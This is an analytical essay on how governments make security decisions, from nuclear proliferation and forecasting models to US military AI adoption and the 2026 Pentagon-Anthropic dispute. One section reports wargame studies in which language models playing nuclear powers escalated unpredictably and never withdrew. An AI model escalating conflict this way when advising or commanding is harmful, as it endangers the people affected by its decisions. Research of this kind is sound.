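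Meanwhile, Indian officials disagreed about whether to build a bomb. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his estimate left out the cost of the reactors. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, thought the bomb too expensive, but he allowed some preparatory work on what officials called a peaceful explosion. Bhabha's successor opposed the work and stopped it. After the successor died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a bomb lobbied Indira Gandhi, by then prime minister, and she eventually approved a test.

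Indira Gandhi consulted a few advisers and nuclear scientists before India's 1974 nuclear test. The defence minister reportedly heard of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister two days before. Nobody asked the armed forces how they would use such a weapon. Gandhi's government was very unpopular, and her support rose by a third in the month after the test, though she also broke a railway strike that month. Sagan admits that none of this proves she had domestic motives, since she never explained her decision.

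South Africa's programme also began too early for its official explanation. President F. W. de Klerk said in 1993 that his country had needed a deterrent because of Soviet expansion in southern Africa, especially the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola in 1975. But the minister of mines had authorised research in 1971, and the prime minister approved building several explosive devices in 1974. According to officials in the programme, nobody consulted the military about the design. The first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver. Sagan thinks the nuclear and mining industries wanted explosives for engineering, and officials worked out a strategy for using them afterwards.

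De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling South Africa's nuclear weapons soon after he took office in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. The security explanation can partly account for this timing, because the war in Angola had already wound down. His government later burned the programme's records. Sagan takes the burning as a strong sign that the government feared what one led by the African National Congress might do with the bombs.

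Sagan used France and Ukraine to illustrate the effect of norms. Charles de Gaulle wanted a French bomb largely because he thought France could not be a great power without one. Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and gave them all up by 1996, although public support for keeping them had risen from 18% to as much as 45% in little over a year. By the 1990s, a new nuclear state would have been associated with North Korea and Iraq, and Western governments were offering money for disarmament and threatening economic penalties.

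But de Gaulle's case is consistent with the single-actor view, because a president who decides for his country and values its prestige can be a unitary actor with prestige in his function *u*. Of Sagan's three explanations, only domestic politics requires the analyst to look at several actors.

Sagan accepted that security explains the largest number of cases. He objected that scholars too often start from a decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. That is a good objection, but an analyst can make the same mistake with domestic interests, because every large programme benefits somebody. In *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, Farago (2025) also replies to Sagan that domestic politics and norms do play a significant part in nuclear decisions, but security concerns influence both. In India, for example, Bhabha would have found it harder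 to lobby for a bomb if China had not just tested one.

In India and South Africa, disputes and interests within the government seem to best explain when the nuclear programme started or stalled and what sort of device it produced. Looking only at which countries faced a serious threat might still have predicted fairly well which ones would eventually want a bomb.

### Whether groups are wiser than individuals

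Leaders who share every goal might still decide differently together than any of them would alone. Psychologists have found several habits of mind that make individuals more warlike. People think worse of a proposal when they hear it came from an opponent. They tend to assume that harm was intentional, as Kennedy may have done when he saw a strategy in Khrushchev's hurried broadcast. They also gamble to avoid a certain loss. Suppose a general will lose 200 soldiers if he retreats. If he stays, he has a one-third chance of losing none and a two-thirds chance of losing 300. The expected loss is 200 either way, but many people would stay.

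Group discussion might correct such errors, because one member can point out what another has missed. Joshua Kertzer and colleagues tested this in three large experiments published in 2022. They gave individuals and small groups the same kinds of problem. In some groups a leader made the decision, and in others the members decided as equals.

The groups were as biased as the individuals, and neither way of organising them made a significant difference. Groups with more varied members did no better and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

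These results support treating a government as one person, at least for these biases, so a psychological theory about individuals may also hold for a cabinet. The experiments are weaker evidence about whole governments, because participants in a short experiment aren't running a navy or protecting their careers. Kertzer and his colleagues tested how people deliberate in groups, which is only part of what Allison was writing about.

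Kertzer has also studied real discussions between American presidents and their advisers. An early version of the work, described by the Center for Political Studies (2022), covers 2,881 discussions from 1947 to 1988. The researchers used machine learning to estimate how hawkish, or inclined to use force, each of 1,073 officials was. In the version published in 2024, they found that hostile policies became more likely as hawks came to dominate the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own leanings.

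That result partly supports both Allison and Krasner. Krasner was right that officials bring their own values to whatever office they hold. But if he was also right that presidents are firmly in charge, it is a little surprising that advisers' views still help predict the outcome. Presidents choose their advisers, though, so a president who is becoming more hawkish may appoint hawks and then agree with them. Researchers can control for his earlier leanings, but not for everything he was thinking when he made the appointment.

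### Language models playing countries

Some researchers run simulated crises in which a language model plays each country. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published simulations with eight imaginary countries, each controlled by a copy of the same model. All five models they tested escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. None ever gave in or withdrew, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

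These games leave out most of what interested Allison. Each country has one player, who sees all the country's information and makes a single choice. When the player orders a blockade, it happens without any admiral resisting, and no department spends the week consulting its ambassadors instead of talking to the Turkish government. Designers can add random accidents, but real accidents are not entirely random. For example, the fighters that went to protect the stray U-2 in 1962 carried nuclear missiles because of Kennedy's own alert.

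Such games may therefore be a fair test of how a language model would behave if a government asked it for advice or put it in command, but they are poor evidence about how governments behave. Using several models for each country, with different information and different jobs, would make the game more realistic. But the designer would have to decide who can overrule whom and who talks to whom, and people who study real governments disagree about both.

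### Calculating a result from what each official wants

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has spent decades forecasting political decisions by calculating them from the wishes of the people involved. For each actor who might influence a decision, he needs to know three things. Position is what the actor wants, on a scale from one extreme to the other. Power is how much the actor could influence the result by trying as hard as possible. Salience is how much the actor cares about this issue compared with its other business. In its simplest form, the forecast is an average of the positions, weighted by power and salience:

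outcome = sum of (power × salience × position) / sum of (power × salience).

Take an invented dispute over limits on a military AI system, where 0 means no limits and 100 means a ban.

| Actor | Power | Salience | Power × salience | Position | Weight × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department head | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Military service | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 50 | 27.0 |
| Agency | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 60 | 19.2 |
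| Legislative committee | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 80 | 20.0 |
| **Total** | | | **1.41** | | **66.2** |

The forecast is 66.2 / 1.41, or about 47, which means moderate limits on the system. An analyst who treated the department as one actor with its head's preferences would have predicted 0. The head is the most powerful of the four actors but is busy with other things, while the service cares a great deal about this issue.

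If the head started to follow the issue closely and his salience rose to 0.9, the forecast would fall sharply, to 33, but would still be far from what he wants. To get a forecast below 10, an analyst would have to rate his power at more than 6, over ten times that of the service. The formula suits issues on which people compromise, but it does badly when somebody can give an order, as Truman did when he stopped the atomic bombing in August 1945. It is also little help when there is no middle position. If the department must either buy the system or not, a forecast of 47 means very little.

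Bueno de Mesquita's own models do more than calculate a weighted average. They use game theory to represent rounds of bargaining, in which actors try to persuade or pressure one another and may change their positions. The version in his 2009 book, *The Predictioneer's Game*, adds a measure of flexibility, which is how strongly an actor prefers reaching an agreement to sticking to its position and losing.

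All of these versions still assume that each actor is unitary. In the example, the military service has one position and one level of concern, although Rhodes's aviators and submariners would hardly have agreed on either. An analyst could split the service into its parts, and those parts into smaller ones, but each split requires more guesses about power and salience.

### The CIA's test

In the 1980s, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used a version of the model on a wide range of questions. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) lists some of them, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, what the Philippines would do about American military bases, and whether disputes over wages could bring down the Italian government. Country experts supplied the figures for each actor. According to the Hoover Institution, former CIA analyst Stanley Feder said that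 the agency made the forecasts before the events and that the model was accurate 90% of the time.

Feder counted a forecast as on target if it was close to what happened, and as a bull's-eye if it was exactly right. Both the model and the experts were on target about 90% of the time, so that figure alone doesn't show that the model was better. But the model hit the bull's-eye in about 60% of cases, and the experts only half as often. Feder also reported that whenever the two disagreed, the model was right.

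The experts provided all the figures, so the model had no information that they lacked. They seem to have known what each person wanted, and how badly, but to have been worse at working out what would happen when all those people met. An expert on Italy, for example, may know forty politicians well and still have trouble keeping all their positions in mind at once. The common criticism that the model depends on experts is therefore only partly right. If the experts misjudge who has power, the forecast will be wrong however good the mathematics is. In the invented case, doubling the head's power from 1.0 to 2.0 lowers the forecast from 47 to 39. But an analyst can see which guess caused the error, which is difficult when an expert gives only a conclusion.

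Feder also used the model to predict when governments in parliamentary systems would fall. If the model predicted a policy far from what the head of government wanted, that leader was likely to lose a vote and perhaps office. He wrote that he and his colleagues had foreseen the fall of several governments this way. In those cases, what the leader wanted was a poor predictor of the policy.

The CIA compared the model with its experts' judgment, but those experts may not have treated each government as one actor. A direct test would compare the model's forecasts with the simple rule that the leader gets what he wants. This would require almost no extra work, because the leader's position is already one of the model's inputs.

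### Easy questions and missing failures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has probably done more than anyone to measure the accuracy of political forecasts, called Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive but had several objections. One was that a high success rate means little if the questions are easy. Suppose that three of 100 governments fall to coups in a year. Someone who predicts no coup for every government will be right 97% of the time but will miss all three coups.

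Bueno de Mesquita replied with the list of CIA questions, few of which look easy. He also pointed to his prediction in *The Predictioneer's Game* that the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit would fail, which he says went against mainstream opinion.

Failed forecasts may also have gone unpublished, which is harder to rule out. The profile *The New Nostradamus* credits Bueno de Mesquita with more than 2,000 remarkably accurate predictions, but many of his clients were governments and companies that do not publish what they buy. A forecaster who is right 60 times in 100 could publish 50 of his successes and five of his failures, and readers would see a success rate of 91%. He could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because clients and editors are also more interested in successes. Bueno de Mesquita's best answer is that he and others have published hundreds of forecasts in academic journals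 and books, mostly before anyone knew the outcome. Readers can check those, although journals may still favour forecasts that look plausible.

Tetlock also doubted that beating individual experts was much of an achievement, because the average of several experts' forecasts usually beats most of them too. He wanted the model compared with simple rules, such as predicting that nothing will change. Bueno de Mesquita ran such a test on about 100 countries. He had his newest model predict, using only data from 1980, how democratic each country would be in every year from 1981 to 2008, and compared its predictions with the assumption that each would stay as it was.

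Until about 1990, assuming no change gave smaller errors on average than the model did. After that the model did better, and its advantage grew. Bueno de Mesquita says that the model was ahead of events, because it predicted changes that came only with the end of the Cold War. A sceptic might reply that a forecast is not a success if the change it predicts comes years late. He also designed this version of the model long after those changes, although he gave it no later data.

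The test is also unhelpful to the case for many actors, because one of Bueno de Mesquita's better-documented results came from a model with a single actor for each country. He regretted leaving out politics inside these countries, but he had no usable data on it, so he considered only the pressure that governments put on one another.

### The European Union as a testing ground

The European Union is a good place to compare forecasting models because its members bargain over many laws in the same way and leave a public record of what they decide. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues compared many models on 162 disputed issues from 66 proposed laws. Experts placed each national government, the European Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 for every issue.

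Some of the models were based closely on the Union's formal rules, including who may propose a law and how many votes it needs. Others were based on the assumption that members would compromise. The compromise models were generally more accurate, and an average of the positions weighted by power and salience, much like the one above, was among the most accurate. The formal rules may matter less than they seem to because governments that will soon have to work together again are reluctant to outvote one another.

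Bueno de Mesquita concedes that his older model did worse than some competing models in this test, after doing well in a smaller one in 1994. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), he then reported that his new model outperformed competing models in most tests on European Union data. The outcomes were already known, so this was a weaker test than forecasting laws still under discussion. He also acknowledged that a newer model by Gerald Schneider and colleagues might be better still.

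These results favour models with many actors for predicting what a group of governments will decide. They are much weaker evidence that an analyst has to look inside each government. Thomson and his colleagues gave France one position on each issue, as if its ministries agreed, and the forecasts were still useful. This may work because the Union requires each government to settle on a position before its minister votes. A government without that requirement might hold several positions at once.

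### Tetlock's forecasters

For his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts, made without formal models, from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, these experts did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Specializing in a region did not make their forecasts about it much better.

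The experts' way of thinking mattered more. Tetlock borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small things. Experts who explained everything by one big idea forecast worse than those who combined several ideas and doubted all of them. An analyst can be a hedgehog about bureaucracies too, so this result doesn't count against the single-actor view in particular. Somebody who attributes every government decision to rivalry between agencies will probably be wrong about as often as somebody who attributes them all to a grand strategy.

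An article in Waging Nonviolence (2016) explains that one dry day does not prove a forecaster wrong if he gave an 80% chance of rain. But if he says 80% on 100 days, it should rain on about 80 of them. Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The forecaster who said 80% on those 100 days scores 0.16 if it rains on 80 of them. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25, and somebody who is certain and right every time scores 0.

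Tetlock and his colleagues later used scores of this kind in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. Some people were consistently better than others. The best forecasters tended to be intelligent, open-minded and well informed about politics, and they changed their forecasts often as news came in. People also did better if they had some training in probability or worked in teams that shared information and argued about their reasons.

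Different working conditions may explain why the forecasting teams did well while Kertzer found groups to be as biased as individuals. Members of the forecasting teams could look things up and bring different facts to the discussion, and they learned over many months how well they had done. Kertzer's groups had to make a decision without that kind of practice. A government may resemble either, depending on whether its officials share what they know and find out when they were wrong.

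*How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, fp21's review of forecasting methods, finds strong evidence that some tools can outdo trained intelligence analysts, though fp21 considers much of the research immature. The tournament researchers did not sort forecasters by whether they pictured each government as one actor or several. They could have done so by asking forecasters to write down, with each probability, whose decision they thought they were predicting.

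## What the US military has done with orders to adopt AI

American defence leaders have issued several public orders to adopt AI and autonomous weapons, and the results of some are now roughly known. If the Pentagon were a single actor, a funded order would fail only when the task was impossible or no longer worth doing. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) compares a number of attempts to carry out these orders. Steckler served as an Army aviation officer and took part in one of the failures.

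### Thousands of drones in two years

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. She said the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, all cheap enough for commanders to risk losing. By August 2025 the armed forces had received only hundreds.

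The Pentagon keeps the exact number of Replicator drones secret, according to The Washington Times (2025). The public estimate comes mainly from T. S. Allen, who had directed the project at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports that he said thousands more drones were on contract and still being built when he left. This was not slow by the Pentagon's usual standards. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (2019) cites an average of more than seven years between the concept for a system and its first operational use. But the department still delivered much less than its second-in-command had promised, and that shortfall needs explaining.

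Hicks expected resistance, and she evidently did not think of her own department as a single actor. In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history, Hicks and Sherman (2026) recall that her staff first called the idea a "Trojan Horse" and then "The Thing". They had the leaders of the armed services agree to a charter for a committee that would tackle one urgent military problem at a time. The charter did not mention that the first problem would be drones. Hicks had seen officials weaken other leaders' plans, so she told fairly few people before her speech.

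Hicks still needed the services, because Replicator had no budget line of its own. She presented the lack of one as a way to avoid "new bureaucracy". She later added that Senate appropriators had objected that summer to giving the Pentagon blanket authority to start programmes between annual budgets, and preferred the services to manage purchases. She also wanted to change how the services bought equipment. Robert Gates, an earlier defense secretary, had got quick results by running projects from his own office, but she thought this had left the services' habits largely unchanged.

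Replicator did have money, though. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists $200 million in the 2024 budget, $300 million that the Pentagon asked to move from other uses, and a request for another $500 million for 2025.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that relying on the services caused several problems. Because the money passed through them, the services insisted on using their existing contracts instead of quicker ones. A committee of the services chose the drones, and some of the officers involved may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which circle an area and then dive into a target. Each costs about $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. One programme office then managed the Switchblade as an aircraft, while another managed it as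 a munition.

Officials' opinions partly depended on their jobs, as Allison would have predicted. At the first meeting after the announcement, some service leaders wanted more market research, and one wanted a definition of "attritable" (the Pentagon's word for expendable) that would not threaten their service's other plans. The regional commands, which would have to fight with the drones, offered lists of systems and volunteered to test them. But Hicks and Sherman say the group was largely working together within 90 minutes, so open opposition does not seem to have been the main problem.

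They put more weight on the number of offices involved. Any one office could stop a programme, but no single office's approval could guarantee its success. Suppose 15 offices must clear a drone and each has a 95% chance of doing so on time. If their delays are independent, there is only a 46% chance that all 15 will clear it on time, even if everybody wants the drone.

### The drone that pilots left behind

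In 2006 an Army task force in Iraq paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. Its commander said the success rate of missions rose from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this by putting Apaches and Shadow drones under one command. The Army was retiring its scout helicopters and needed something to replace them. The Shadow was already familiar, and an Apache pilot could take control of it.

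The Shadow worked poorly with the Apache. It took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Apache crews were too busy to deal with its technical problems as well as their own sensors. Some units stopped taking their Shadows to war. One company commander told Steckler that "more reliable and lethal" surveillance aircraft were already available where his unit was going.

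The Army kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. It was still publishing papers praising the idea in 2024, months after announcing the programme's end. Steckler blames a culture that promotes officers who persist and report success, and a lack of ways for junior leaders to say that something isn't working. The programme had momentum like the Manhattan Project's, but the people who kept it going were also getting reports that it worked.

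Those reports are a reason to be cautious about official claims in general. In June 2025, two months before Replicator's deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the program had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands of systems, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*.

A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the drone for watching the ground, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Allison's organisational behaviour model predicts this kind of change when a task moves to another department. Army aviators wanted the Shadow to act as extra eyes for a helicopter. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre said that investing too much in drones would start "taking away from manned platforms".

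### More targets and a copied drone

Other projects moved much faster. Project Maven began in 2017 with the task of having software pick out objects in video. Kreps (2025) notes in *AI on the Frontline* that it had senior sponsors and its own funding, and went from training algorithms to live use in under a year. Google withdrew after its employees protested in 2018, but Maven continued, and American forces fighting Iran in 2026 used a version made by the software company Palantir.

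Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, for how much Maven sped up the work:

| Stage | Targets processed per day |
|---|---|
| Before computer vision | Fewer than 100 |
| With computer vision | 1,000 |
| With the language model Claude added | 5,000 |

(Claude's maker, Anthropic, fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over how the military might use it.) The figures come from one official, and processing a target is not the same as attacking it. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day, so the 5,000 figure is better read as the system's capacity than as a count of what the armed forces did. Steckler also thinks the bombing achieved little strategically, so processing targets faster did not necessarily make the war more successful.

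The other fast case is the LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that engineers copied from the Iranian Shahed. Its maker, SpektreWorks, may have as few as 15 employees. The company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 through a programme for speeding up purchases, and American forces were flying the drone in combat less than a year later.

The contrast with Replicator is smaller than it first looks. According to Aviation Today (2025), the Switchblade's maker said in December 2024 that it had begun deliveries for Replicator, well before the deadline. Replicator fell short on quantity, but nobody yet knows whether SpektreWorks could make thousands of drones quickly.

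### Why some orders worked

How much the people receiving the technology had to change explains the successes and failures better than whether a project had a powerful sponsor. Replicator fell short even though it had such a sponsor in Hicks.

Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in 2018 that a military's ability to adopt an innovation depends on money and on how far it must reorganise. Adoption is hardest when it disrupts what an organisation sees as its main task, or lowers the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier but at first valued it mostly for launching planes to spot for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw sooner that carriers could strike on their own. The Army's use of the Shadow seems to repeat the British mistake. Horowitz later joined the Pentagon and helped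 to design Replicator, so at least one of its planners understood the problem well.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) offers a complementary explanation. Current AI makes predictions, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. To be useful, it needs plenty of good data and people who can agree on what to do with the predictions. Both are easier to find when a task already follows settled procedures, so Lindsay expected AI to do best in the most bureaucratic parts of a military, including logistics, administration and intelligence analysis. Allison had described routines mainly as a limit on what leaders could do, but Lindsay argues that they also make tasks possible to automate.

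Maven fits this well, because analysts were already searching large amounts of imagery for known kinds of object, and headquarters could adopt the software without retraining every battalion. But Lindsay also warned readers to expect disappointment from military AI, because war is unpredictable. The scale of Maven's use against Iran suggests he was too pessimistic about at least some wartime tasks.

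War might explain the difference, though not every case fits. War on the Rocks argues that bureaucratic politics matters less in a crisis and more when officials are dividing up scarce resources. That is consistent with the LUCAS reaching combat during a war and Replicator being a peacetime purchase. But Maven was in use long before the war with Iran, and the Pentagon moved too slowly during the war in Iraq. Troops there urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand mines, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. When Gates proposed buying thousands of the vehicles, he recalled, "not a single senior official, civilian or military" supported him, but he made them the department's top purchasing priority the same day.

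Gates illustrates Krasner's point that a leader who pays attention can overrule his organisation. He also had an almost unlimited budget for the vehicles and was buying a proven design. Hicks had neither advantage for Replicator as a whole, and she left office before the deadline. There are too few cases, and too many differences between them, to tell which difference mattered most.

### The order to become "AI-first"

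In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy directing the whole department to become an "AI-first" force. It said that adding AI to existing ways of working would not be enough, and called for "re-imagining" them. If Horowitz and Lindsay are right, changing how the department works is the difficult kind of adoption.

Steckler found that by August the armed forces were still using AI mostly for narrow jobs in intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that their drones still depended heavily on pilots. Seven months is too short to judge such a broad strategy, especially in a department that can be slow to change. The Army, for example, took 12 years to replace its fitness test.

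Hegseth's Pentagon has moved quickly on changes that leaders can make by signing an order. It has abolished the slow formal process for deciding what the forces needed, and replaced the old programme offices with executives who each control a whole category of equipment. That should prevent another split like the one over the Switchblade. But in 2025 the Pentagon also cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%, which could slow adoption later if soldiers do not trust poorly tested equipment.

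Leaders can also disagree about which reorganisation will help. The Pentagon moved its main AI office into its research and development branch, and officials called this a step towards a "uniform, AI-first push". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that the move could have the opposite effect, by leading the forces to think AI is still experimental.

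A leader can more easily order units to accept new equipment than to find a good use for it. Truman needed only a few people to obey when he stopped the atomic bombing, but Hegseth's strategy requires thousands of officers to work out what "AI-first" means for their own units.

### Factories or divided purposes

These cases may mostly show how hard it is to build good drones, a problem that even a perfectly united Pentagon would have faced. The best object-recognition software that fits on a small device performs about 30% worse than laboratory versions. Ukraine has an urgent reason to want autonomous drones, since Russian jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot. Yet it trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025 because people still outperform the machines.

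A single actor would also have had the same factories. The United States restricts Chinese parts in its weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building drones there was "literally 100 times more expensive" as a result. A single actor might want both cheap drones and independence from China, and accept fewer drones to get that independence, so the restriction need not be a sign of division.

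For Replicator, this objection is partly right. At $100,000 each, $500 million would buy 5,000 Switchblades. The money also had to pay for boats, software and other aircraft, but price alone does not seem to explain why only hundreds arrived. Allen's remark about the assembly line suggests that the drones were late because the factories were slow or because the orders reached them late. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, since a factory that gets its order six months late will probably deliver six months late. But the Pentagon was responsible for the split offices and the old contracts, and better factories would not have removed them.

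The Shadow is a clearer test, because the Army already had the drones. Technical faults explain why pairing the Shadow with the Apache failed, but not why the Army kept the pairing for a decade and rewarded units for persisting. Still, this could have happened without officers having opposing aims. Most of them probably wanted Apache units to fight well. The crews knew that the Shadow did not help, but the Army gave them little reason to tell their superiors.

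### What delivery figures reveal about intent

The number of Replicator drones depended on contracts, committees and factories as well as on intent. A foreign analyst who concluded from that number that Washington was not serious about China would be making the same mistake as Melvin Laird, who inferred Soviet strategy from the number of Soviet missiles. The promise of thousands of drones is not straightforward evidence of intent either, because Hicks's team wrote the announcement partly to deter China and consulted intelligence experts about the wording.

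Similarly, Maven's figures show that the armed forces could process many more targets, but not that anyone had first decided to attack more. The easier process may have made a larger campaign more attractive, in which case the technology helped to shape the aim.

Slow adoption is just as easy to misread. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, one warship's captain delayed installing a software update that used AI. A defense official told Steckler that the captain was unsure about using the system in combat. The leaders urging the Navy to adopt AI might well have shared that worry if they had been on board. Yet in a table of adoption rates, his ship would count as resisting the Pentagon's policy.

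## How parts of the US government treated one AI company in 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Replicator and the "AI-first" strategy had required the armed forces to find uses for new technology, whereas this order required officials to give up a tool that many of them already used. By October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Meanwhile, other officials bought Claude or publicly praised Anthropic.

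### What each side wanted

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. According to a Reuters report in Military Times, Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on the military's classified networks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company later told a court that the Pentagon had insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons.

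The day before Trump's order, Anthropic's chief executive explained these exceptions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He noted that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he feared that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because he thought current models were too unreliable to control them, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

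The Pentagon said it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman Sean Parnell noted is illegal, or to develop weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). It objected to letting a supplier decide such matters. In a statement printed by MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche argued that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, and that control of operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that a heavily restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation.

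Both positions are reasonable, and they conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its exceptions had not affected any mission. The two sides were mainly arguing about who would decide on uses that neither was proposing yet.

### From announcement to designation

A supply chain risk designation is a government finding that bars a supplier from some or all federal or defence work. Anthropic said that the government had never before publicly applied one to an American company. On 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic refused the department's offer. Nolan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that this was the department's "best and final" offer. On 27 February, Trump posted his order on social media, with a six-month phase-out period, and Hegseth posted that he was directing his department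 to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

For this reason some accounts date the designation to February. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces a court order, according to which Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received a letter about it on 4 March, and the Pentagon confirmed it to reporters the next day. A six-month period would end on 27 August if counted from the posts, or on 3 September if counted from the determination.

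The letter was also narrower than Hegseth's post, which had implied that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the letter covered only the use of Claude in work for the department.

Hegseth relied on two federal laws, one meant to protect the defence industrial base and the other covering federal purchasing more broadly. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

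### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and American forces reportedly used Claude in the war. This did not break the order, because the phase-out had only just begun. It seems odd to rely in combat on a supplier the government had just called a danger, but Hegseth was worried about losing a model in the middle of an operation, and removing Claude in the first week of a war might have caused that. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition.

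Three weeks into the phase-out, the Reuters report in Military Times described staff obeying reluctantly. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some had gone back to Microsoft Excel for work that Claude had been doing. Others were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

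An official could make that bet without opposing the policy. Suppose that replacing Claude immediately would cost an office 10. If the office waits and the two sides settle, it pays nothing. If it waits and they do not settle, it must replace Claude in a hurry, at a cost of 14. With a chance *q* of a settlement, the expected cost of waiting is

(1 − *q*) × 14,

which is less than 10 whenever *q* is above about 29%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the risk to the official's career. But they show how a friendly remark about Anthropic from anyone senior could slow the phase-out, by making a settlement seem likelier.

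There were technical reasons for delay too. Palantir had built parts of Maven with Claude and would have to rebuild them. A contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people told the BBC that the department had been using Claude until the previous week for intelligence work and operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven. Prensa Libre carried the BBC's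 report in Spanish.

Michael and these sources cannot both be right about Maven unless they meant different parts of it. Michael was responsible for the phase-out, so he had a reason to describe it as nearly finished. Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and they included contractors and former officials who may not have seen the latest changes. The same caution applies to the reports of slow-rolling in March, since people who dislike an order are more likely to complain about it to a reporter. Nobody outside the Pentagon has published a list of which systems used Claude and when each stopped.

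The BBC could not establish why the Pentagon missed the August deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, thought the delay showed how hard it is to remove a model once it is built into a system. Finishing in just over seven months was quick compared with the contractor's estimate of 12 to 18 months.

### What other officials did

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding flaws in software. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) describes this as contradicting the Pentagon's position. Michael had given an explanation in May, when he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling because of its cybersecurity capabilities. A single actor could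 ban a supplier from weapons work and still use that supplier's best tool against hackers without contradicting itself, but it would be harder to explain why that actor trusted the company with some of its most secret work.

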